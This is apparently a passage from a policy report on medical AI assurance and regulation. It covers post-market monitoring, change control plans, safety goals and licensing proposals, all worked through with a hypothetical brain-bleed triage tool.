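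The contract also doesn't give ECRI any power to act on what it finds. Yesil calls it infrastructure building, not instant enforcement. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they install a device, who has the authority to override it, suspend it across a department and put it back into use. This is good advice for any monitoring scheme, because an alarm set off by 12 misses in 150 bleeds can't protect patients if nobody is allowed to switch the software off.

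### Permission to change a device in advance

When monitoring finds a problem, the company will probably want to retrain the model. In the United States, it normally needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that could improve several times a year, and it discourages companies from fixing faults.

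A predetermined change control plan avoids the repeated applications. The maker submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised it, the maker can carry out the listed changes without asking again. A plan for the bleed-flagging software could look like this:

1. Description of changes. The maker will retrain the model on more scans from mobile scanners in order to miss fewer bleeds on them. It will not extend the software to children or to other conditions.
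2. Modification protocol. The maker states where the new scans will come from, how it will retrain the model and what the new version has to achieve, for example at least 95% sensitivity overall, at least 90% on mobile scanners and no loss of specificity. A version that fails stays in the laboratory. The protocol also covers how the maker will tell hospitals about the update and monitor it.
3. Impact assessment. The maker compares the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together. A model that finds more bleeds on mobile scanners may also raise more false flags on them, which could delay other patients.

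The test in the protocol is critical. Suppose each new version must miss no more than 10 of 200 bleeds to pass. A version that truly misses 7% will pass about one time in six, and one that truly misses 5% will fail about four times in ten. If the maker keeps trying versions on the same 200 bleeds until one passes, it may well release one worse than the original. The plan should therefore require a larger test set and fresh scans for each attempt, which makes frequent updates expensive.

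Plans also can't cover changes in use. The FDA can authorise the retraining of a model, but a company can't predict when radiologists will start to trust it too much. Armoundas and Singh recommend distinguishing a plan for changes to the product from a plan for changes in how people use it.

Section 515C of the American device statute, which created these plans, also limits one way standards could slip. When a later product uses a device with a plan as its predicate, the FDA compares the new product with the version of the device it originally cleared, not with any version the company has since changed under the plan.

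The EU's device regulation has no exact equivalent of the American approach. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For other devices, the maker must tell the notified body about plans for substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. The AI Act comes closer. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker defined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

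Europe's transitional rules allow some devices to stay on sale under the older directives, but a device loses that right if its maker significantly changes its design or intended purpose. This gives companies an incentive to keep selling an old model that has a certificate, even if a better one is ready.

### A device built on another company's model

The maker of a generative product often does not decide when its device changes, although a change control plan relies on the maker having that control. For example, a company that sells a headache chatbot may send each question to a large language model that another firm hosts. Armoundas and Singh note that such models are expected to evolve, that device makers may know little about their training data, and that the models are not themselves medical devices.

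Suppose the supplier replaces the chatbot's underlying model with a version that is better at most tasks. The chatbot may then give different advice to someone with a sudden severe headache, even though its own code has not changed. The maker's tests were all done on the previous version, and device law does not require the supplier to warn anyone.

A device maker that uses a supplier's model can partly protect itself by contracting for a fixed version and running the same few hundred test questions every night to catch an unannounced change. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the maker must then choose between an update it hasn't fully tested and withdrawing its product. A few hundred questions are also too few to reveal a rare but dangerous answer. A maker that runs the model on its own computers has much more control but loses the supplier's improvements.

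### Which claims each change reopens

An assurance case makes it easier to decide how much work a change requires, because it shows which claims depend on what changed. The table uses the case for the bleed-flagging software.

| What changed | Part of the case to reopen |
|---|---|
| The hospital buys more mobile scanners | The assumption that its patients and scanners resemble the study's, and with it the miss rate |
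| The maker retrains the model | The miss rate, the list of hazards and the balance of benefits and risks |
| The maker rewrites the code that attaches flags | The risk of flags on the wrong patient's scan |
| Radiologists start to dismiss reminders | The claim that reminders halve the harm |
| Doctors begin to treat a missing flag as an all-clear | The risk from that mistake |
| Surgeons find a better treatment for late-detected bleeds | The estimate that delay harms one patient in five |
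| A rival product misses only 1% of bleeds | The limit on acceptable risk |
| The hospital stops having a radiologist read every scan | The stated context, so the entire case |

A change control plan mainly covers retraining, and accuracy monitoring mainly covers the miss rate. Neither would reveal that radiologists dismiss the reminders, although the software could easily record how long each scan waits after a reminder appears. The estimates based on expert opinion most need data from real use, but they are also the ones makers are least likely to monitor, because no regulator's form has a place to report them.

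The case in the last row is the most serious and the easiest to overlook. A hospital short of radiologists might decide that nobody needs to read the unflagged scans of low-risk patients. It would then be using the software to rule out bleeds, although the software was certified to reorder a queue. The software would perform exactly as before, so monitoring its accuracy would not reveal the change.

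### Does monitoring turn patients into test subjects?

Someone could object that if a company learns about its device's faults by watching what happens to patients, those patients are taking part in an experiment. In a clinical trial, participants give consent, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and a monitoring board can stop the trial early. Patients whose scans go through the bleed-flagging software usually have none of these protections.

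Patients do bear the risk, as the objection says, but they would bear it without monitoring too, because use in hospitals will always include situations that no test covered. Suppose the miss rate doubles at twenty hospitals at once. Without monitoring, the harm continues. If each hospital monitors alone and needs 150 bleeds to detect the change, the software will miss about 150 extra bleeds across all of them, and by the maker's estimates about 15 patients will be seriously harmed. If the hospitals pool their data, they will need only 150 bleeds in total. The software will then miss 7 or 8 extra bleeds before the change is detected, and on average fewer than one patient will be seriously harmed.

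The objection is much stronger when a regulator accepts weaker evidence before release in return for monitoring afterwards, as the FDA is considering for generative AI. Some patients then face a risk that a longer study would have found before release, so they should have some of the protections of a trial. The maker could start with a few hospitals, decide in advance how many misses would lead it to switch the software off, and have someone outside the company count them. The European radiologists' panel also suggested that hospitals consider telling patients about serious AI-related problems. The first sign of a fault that kills one patient in 10,000 is likely to be a death, so even these measures may not be enough when the harm is rare and severe.

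## What should assurance aim for?

A maker needs to know what it is trying to achieve before it can decide how many missed bleeds should lead it to switch off its software. People who work on safety have proposed at least five goals: removing every risk that can be removed, keeping risk below a published number, showing that benefits outweigh risks, showing that patients do better than under current care, and building the capacity to notice failures and recover from them. A device that helps many patients and harms nobody does well on all five, but the goals conflict when a device helps most patients and harms a few.

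### Twenty deaths prevented, two caused

Suppose twenty hospitals run the bleed-flagging software on 100,000 head scans a year, 10,000 of them from mobile scanners in intensive care. Radiologists reach most bleeds sooner, which saves 20 lives a year, but two intensive care patients a year die who would otherwise have lived.

Before the hospitals bought the software, radiologists read intensive care scans first. Now they read flagged scans first, so if the software misses a bleed on a scan from a mobile scanner, they read that scan later than they would have before. Intensive care patients gain nothing in return, because their scans were already read first.

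No real hospital would know these numbers so exactly. Fixing them leaves only the disagreement about what to aim for.

### The case for each goal

The best argument for removing every removable risk is that a preventable death is very hard to justify to the patient's family, however good the device's overall results are. But almost any risk can be removed with enough spending, and the surest way to remove all of a device's risks is to keep it off the market. Supporters of this goal therefore usually ask makers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means stopping when a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This makes the goal workable, but a maker can do everything practicable and still have a dangerous product. For example, a program that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can build and still be unfit to drive a car.

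A published number closes that gap. Everyone knows the standard in advance, and outsiders can check whether a device meets it, as in Levy and Perl's scheme. Guaranteed safe AI can also end in such a number. However, a limit on harm leaves out benefit. A limit of one seriously harmed patient per 10,000 scans would block a device that harms two and saves fifty, but admit one that neither harms nor helps anyone. The authority could set a looser limit for more useful devices. It would then still be weighing benefits against risks, but it would have the advantage of doing so in public and before seeing any maker's results.

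Current legal tests mostly concern whether benefits outweigh risks. Medicine has long worked this way, since surgery and chemotherapy injure people in order to help them. The main objection is that a good overall result can hide who is harmed. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that better overall results are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already suffer the most injustice. A regulator can partly meet this objection by weighing benefits and risks separately for each group.

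Comparing a device with current care is realistic, because current care also causes deaths. A regulator that judges every device against perfection will leave patients with tired radiologists and long queues. But the value of the comparison depends on the care chosen for it. Habli warns against treating clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, as the main benchmark, since it may not suit new or unforeseen situations. A device can also easily improve on a night shift in which one radiologist covers three hospitals, when hiring a second radiologist might help patients more than any software. A fairer comparison would be with the best care the hospital could realistically provide.

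The goal of noticing and recovering from failure comes from resilience engineering, which studies how organisations cope with the unexpected. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) made the case for it in healthcare in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. They describe the usual approach, Safety-I, as trying to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, and propose Safety-II, which tries to ensure that as many things as possible go right. Under Safety-I, if a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, safety managers study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Yet those successes happen largely because staff adjust to conditions that no procedure covers. An intensive care nurse, for instance, may see one of a patient's pupils widen and phone the radiologist without waiting for a flag. A hospital that never studies such calls might introduce a rule that prevents them.

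Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, objects that "go right" is too vague to be useful. Things go right when patients enjoy their hospital meals, and also when profits rise after a hospital cuts its staff, even though the cuts may well make patients less safe. She also thinks people learn the wrong lesson from success, because most major accidents result from the overconfidence that follows it. Hollnagel and colleagues, however, want hospitals to combine Safety-II with Safety-I and stay alert to possible failure.

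A hospital can also make the goal of resilience specific enough to test. In a drill, it could put stored scans with known bleeds in a queue without flags and time how long staff take to find them. This would measure how well the hospital recovers from a miss, but a regulator couldn't use the result to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Resilience is therefore more useful alongside another goal than in place of one.

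### Who passes the software, and who bears the risk

The table applies each goal to the two deaths. For the published number, it uses the maker's limit of one seriously harmed patient per 10,000 scans and counts only deaths. Two deaths in 100,000 scans are 0.2 per 10,000, well within the limit. But both deaths come from the 10,000 mobile scans, where the rate is twice the limit.

| Goal | Can the hospitals use the software? | What the goal leaves out |
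|---|---|---|
| Remove every removable risk | Only if they go back to reading intensive care scans first | Who should bear the risks that remain |
| Stay below a published number | Yes if the limit is an average, no if it applies to each group | Whether the people at risk accept the number |
| Benefits outweigh risks | Yes, by 18 lives a year | Who gains and who loses |
| Better than current care | Yes for patients as a whole, no for those in intensive care | Whether the losers have any say |
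| Notice and recover | Only if staff can detect the extra deaths and change the queue | How many deaths to tolerate before then |

None of the goals includes consent. Many of these patients are unconscious, and even a patient who could refuse the software would wait behind people whose scans it had flagged.

One substitute is to ask what people would have agreed to beforehand. Someone who lives near one of the hospitals doesn't know whether a future brain bleed would bring them to the emergency department or happen in intensive care. The software lowers their overall chance of dying, so they have a good reason to accept it. This argument would fail if both deaths were among people with a lifelong condition, such as an implant that makes their scans hard to read, because they would know in advance that they were likely to bear the risk and get none of the benefit. The software would then be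 much harder to defend, even though the totals would be the same.

### Releasing a device to some patients only

*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) considers what to do with an algorithm that works worse for some groups. The developer can delay it for everyone, release it for everyone, or release it only for the groups it serves well. The paper argues that the last option is sometimes right.

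Their easier example is a tool from the University of Cambridge that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The developers used data from almost a million women and left men out. There is one man with breast cancer for every 100 women, so a version for men would have had much less data behind it and might have given bad advice. Leaving men out made them no worse off, and delaying the tool would have harmed women without helping men.

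The harder example is DermAssist, a Google app that assesses skin conditions, including possible melanoma. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model came from people with the darkest skin type. There isn't enough public information to show whether the app harms dark-skinned users. If it gives them more false alarms but still helps them overall, Vandersluis and Savulescu would release it to everyone with separate accuracy figures for each group. If it does them more harm than good, they see a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned users while the company urgently gathers more data.

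They attach conditions to this. The excluded patients' care must not get worse, and the developer must be open about why it has left them out. Regulators must check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the developer carries out its plan to end it. Without such checks, a company could sell a cheap version for the majority and never extend it to the excluded patients.

*Generalization* warns that leaving out groups defined by social rather than biological differences may prolong old injustices. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which gives extra, but not infinite, weight to benefits for worse-off people. They would give excluded patients priority in other ways, such as easier access to specialists.

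Quite different theories of justice can agree that a device should not go to everyone. In an example from *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, an algorithm detects an eye disease in 89% of affected patients in one group and 100% of all other affected patients, while ordinary care could easily detect 90%. A libertarian can object that doctors would be deceiving patients who expect at least ordinary care. A utilitarian can object that using the algorithm only for the other patients would detect more disease. The utilitarian objection also applies to the bleed-flagging software, since preventing 20 deaths and causing none is better than preventing 20 and causing 2.

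But leaving patients out does not protect them when the software reorders a shared queue. If the software skipped mobile scans, those scans would all wait behind the flagged ones, and more than two intensive care patients might die. To protect these patients, the hospitals would also have to return to reading intensive care scans first. This might delay a few flagged scans and lose some of the 20 lives, but probably not many, because only a tenth of the scans come from intensive care.

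Now suppose that nobody can identify the patients at risk in advance, so the hospitals can't treat them differently. Vandersluis and Savulescu would lean towards delay until the algorithm works reasonably well for them. Here, each year of delay would cost 18 lives on balance. If a death in the harmed group counts as much as w deaths elsewhere, delay is better only when:

2w > 20, so w > 10

Someone might accept such a high weight because they think causing a death is far worse than failing to prevent one. But if nobody can identify the patients in the group in advance, those patients don't know they are in it either, so they would have had good reason to agree to the software beforehand. In this version, releasing the software with close monitoring seems better than delaying it.

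### A limit and a duty together

Some safety engineers say makers of safety-critical AI should argue for two separate claims. The first is that, with a stated level of confidence, the risk is below an absolute limit. The second is that the maker has reduced the risk as far as the state of the art reasonably allows.

Suppose the limit is one seriously harmed patient per 10,000 scans. If the rate is 1.5, the maker must keep improving the software or abandon it, even after doing everything practicable. If the rate is 0.6, the software meets the limit, but the maker must still make a $20,000 change that would lower the rate to 0.3. The maker could reasonably refuse to spend $50 million to lower it from 0.3 to 0.29.

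European device law already contains something like the duty, but it sets no general numerical limit. One way to set a limit is to require that a device cause less harm overall than current practice, so that its benefits count too. The bleed-flagging software would meet that limit, with a net saving of 18 lives a year. The duty would still require action on the two deaths, because hospitals can easily read intensive care scans first. Applying both the limit and the duty gives a sensible answer in this case, which is to fix the queue before releasing the software.

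This approach works less well when the fix is expensive. If saving the two patients required new scanners costing $50 million, the maker could meet both requirements without preventing the deaths. An average limit would not protect intensive care patients, so the authority would need a separate limit for each group it can identify. People can also disagree about what "reasonably" means, and the maker has to renew the second claim whenever the technology improves.

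### Who should decide what is acceptable?

Makers know the most about their devices, but they earn money only if someone declares the devices acceptable. Regulators can hold every maker to the same limit, but they can't see how each hospital runs its queue. A hospital can see and change this, but it may be tempted to accept more risk if the software saves staff time. Patients bear the risk but usually have the least say in how much is acceptable.

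Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take a meaningful part in the decision. Leveson similarly defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable. Neither idea settles what to do when stakeholders disagree. In the example, emergency patients greatly outnumber those in intensive care, so a simple vote among patients could favour leaving the queue as it is. Participation protects a small group only if that group also has a limit the majority cannot override.

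A reasonable division would give each party the part of the decision it can make best. The regulator would set the limits in public, with help from patients in the groups at risk. The maker would supply the evidence, and the hospital would decide whether its own patients, scanners and staff meet the conditions. Individual patients would make their own choice where possible, for example about whether to follow a chatbot's advice, and would otherwise get a plain explanation.

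### Releasing a harmful device or delaying a useful one

A regulator can err by letting a harmful device onto the market or by keeping a useful one off it. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 radiology systems were less accurate on data from outside their development datasets. Accuracy fell by 5% or less in about half of the systems and by more than 20% in a few. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily injure anyone, but faulty software can. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route, killed several patients in the 1980s.

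The evidence about delay is mostly anecdotal. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that some manufacturers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of getting FDA permission. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from a group that generally favours lighter regulation, describes developers who remove useful functions, such as urgent alerts, so that their software won't count as a device. Neither source estimates how many patients lost out, and some of the abandoned tools may not have worked.

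In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated the trade-off for medicines. They calculated what chance of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual standard is 2.5%. They found that the best figure was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The right amount of caution therefore depends on what happens to patients without the product. A brain bleed can kill within hours, but a radiologist will read the scan even if the hospital has no software, so delaying the software does less harm than withholding the only treatment for a fatal disease.

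The harm from a mistake also depends on how long it takes to reverse. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that the bleed-flagging software will save 18 lives a year on balance, but see a 10% chance that it will cause 50 additional deaths a year. A one-year study would settle the question. Delaying release for the study would lose an expected 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 lives. Immediate release would lose an expected 0.1 × 50 = 5 lives for each year that a harmful product stayed in use. The study is therefore better if hospitals would take more than about three years to discover the harm and stop using the software. Immediate release is better with good monitoring across many hospitals, but probably not with incident reports alone.

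When software that sorts scans misses a bleed, the patients harmed are hard to identify, as are those harmed by delays in releasing such software. This makes one common criticism of regulators less convincing here, namely that they are too cautious because the victims of a bad product are visible and the victims of delay are not. According to Kim, the FDA now counts a patient's lack of access to a potentially life-saving treatment as a safety concern, which he sees as part of a shift away from testing before release. Counting the harm from delay is reasonable, but it justifies earlier release only if somebody actually monitors the devices afterwards.

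### Proposals for reform

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether generative AI should be licensed as doctors are. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, sets out their plan in a table. The AI would first take examinations and complete a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems. It would then have a defined scope of practice, and each hospital could narrow or withdraw its privileges. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for mistakes in higher-risk functions, while the developer would be liable for mistakes in lower-risk functions that the AI performs more independently.

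Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a more detailed proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman illustrated it for Penn LDI with a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to match or beat the median recent human candidate's score on all three US medical licensing examinations. It would then see patients while clinicians reviewed its cases, and might earn a licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe alone. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the scheme.

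This plan is attractive because the AI gains independence in stages and people in places without doctors get care. Its benchmark is the performance of human clinicians, so it has the same weaknesses as other comparisons of a device with current care. An AI could also see far more patients than a doctor. A supervised period of 300 visits without a dangerous mistake supports a rate of such mistakes below 1%. At a 1% rate, a new doctor would endanger a few patients a month, but an AI that saw a million patients could endanger 10,000 before anyone noticed a pattern.

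In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports Emanuel's view that requiring human oversight could worsen results as models become more accurate. This could happen if reviewers overrule correct advice more often than they catch mistakes. The claim needs testing for each task, since radiologists in Geneva caught 47 of the 53 bleeds their software missed.

The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill that the conservative group ALEC offers to state legislators, would have states license autonomous clinical AI as a new class of healthcare provider. Bergman would prefer states to leave certifying competence to the federal government and focus on matters such as supervision and enforcement.

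*A separate framework for academic medical centres.* Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts support the plan. Different rules make sense for a hospital that builds its own model, because it can test the model on its own patients and change it quickly. But the hospital would also be judging its own work, and the case for different rules no longer holds if it passes the model to a hospital with different patients.

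*Treating medical AI like drugs, or giving it a new centre.* Kim thinks the 510(k) route is wrong for trained models, because two models with the same design can behave very differently. If AI stays within device law, he would require a new product to perform at least as well as its predicate on recent data not used to train it. This requirement is harder to meet if the FDA allows a smaller margin. Suppose the bleed-flagging software and its predicate both miss 5% of bleeds. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new product misses at most two percentage points more, each would have to be tested on about 1,500 bleeds, or fewer if both read the same scans. With a margin of five points, about 235 each would be enough.

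Kim would also let the FDA refuse clearance because of likely uses that the maker hasn't listed. His example is stroke software that sorts scans but that doctors might gradually come to use for diagnosis.

His more radical suggestion is to regulate medical AI as a drug. Nobody can predict everything a drug does from its chemistry, so regulators rely on trials, and he argues that trained models need trials too. These could often be cheaper than drug trials, because many models can be tested on the same stored data. Kim admits that the FDA's drug centre lacks expertise in AI and that new applications for every update would be awkward. The analogy is also limited for the bleed-flagging software, because reordering a queue may save lives in one hospital and do nothing in another, whereas a pill works in much the same way in both.

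In the long term, Kim favours a new FDA centre that would evaluate medical AI, maintain test data and set benchmarks. He acknowledges that the agency's 2025 staff cuts make this harder, but thinks the government's interest in AI could make it politically possible. A new centre could pursue any of the five goals, so Congress would still have to choose among them.

Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable", citing the Epic sepsis model. Local validation is the only one of these reforms that hospitals can begin without a new law. Small hospitals would still have to pool their results or use the manufacturer's figures.

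State test programmes might help provide evidence that AI tools work. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI sees the lack of such evidence as a bigger obstacle than policy (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026). A 2025 *JAMA* report also called for better ways to measure effectiveness in clinics, as well as wider FDA oversight (Stanford Law School, *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*, 2025).

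These proposals suit different products. Licensing makes most sense for an AI that talks to patients and decides what to do next. For the bleed-flagging software, a direct comparison with its predicate and a check at each hospital would probably add more assurance than an examination.

### Wording the certificate

Whichever reform a country adopts, the certificate should state a claim that somebody could find to be false. "This software is safe" is too vague for that. A certificate for the bleed-flagging software might read:

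- Claim: Version 1.0 is acceptably safe for moving adults' emergency head CT scans to the front of the queue when it suspects a bleed. It must not be used to rule out a bleed.
- Context: A radiologist reads every scan. A reminder appears when an unflagged scan has waited 30 minutes. Radiologists read intensive care scans first, with or without a flag. About 2% of scans show a bleed.
- Evidence: In a study of 10,000 stored scans, the software flagged 190 of 200 bleeds (95%, with a confidence interval from 91% to 98%). It also flagged 980 of the 9,800 scans without a bleed. It missed 3 of the 20 bleeds on mobile scanners, too few to give a reliable rate.
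- Residual risk: Missed bleeds lead to serious harm in about 1 patient per 10,000 scans. The study is compatible with 1.8. The regulator's limit is 2.
- Unknowns: No trial has shown that patients live longer or recover better. The harm from delay and the effect of the reminder are expert estimates. Nobody has measured how far a missing flag misleads radiologists. There may be hazards that nobody has listed.
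- Expiry: The certificate lapses after two years. It lapses at once if a radiologist no longer reads every scan, if the hospital turns off the reminder or stops reading intensive care scans first, or if the maker changes the model outside its authorised plan. The regulator will suspend it if the software misses 12 or more bleeds in a monitoring sample of 150.

This draft sets the limit at 2 because the study cannot support the maker's original limit of 1. The figure of 1.8 accounts only for uncertainty about the miss rate, so the true risk could be higher if the experts are wrong about delay or the reminder.

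The maker should sign the statement of the evidence, the regulator the statement of the limit, and the hospital the statement of the context, so that it is clear who has to act when one of them stops being true. A radiologist on a night shift will not read these statements and needs a shorter version on the screen, such as "Misses about 1 bleed in 20. Read every scan."
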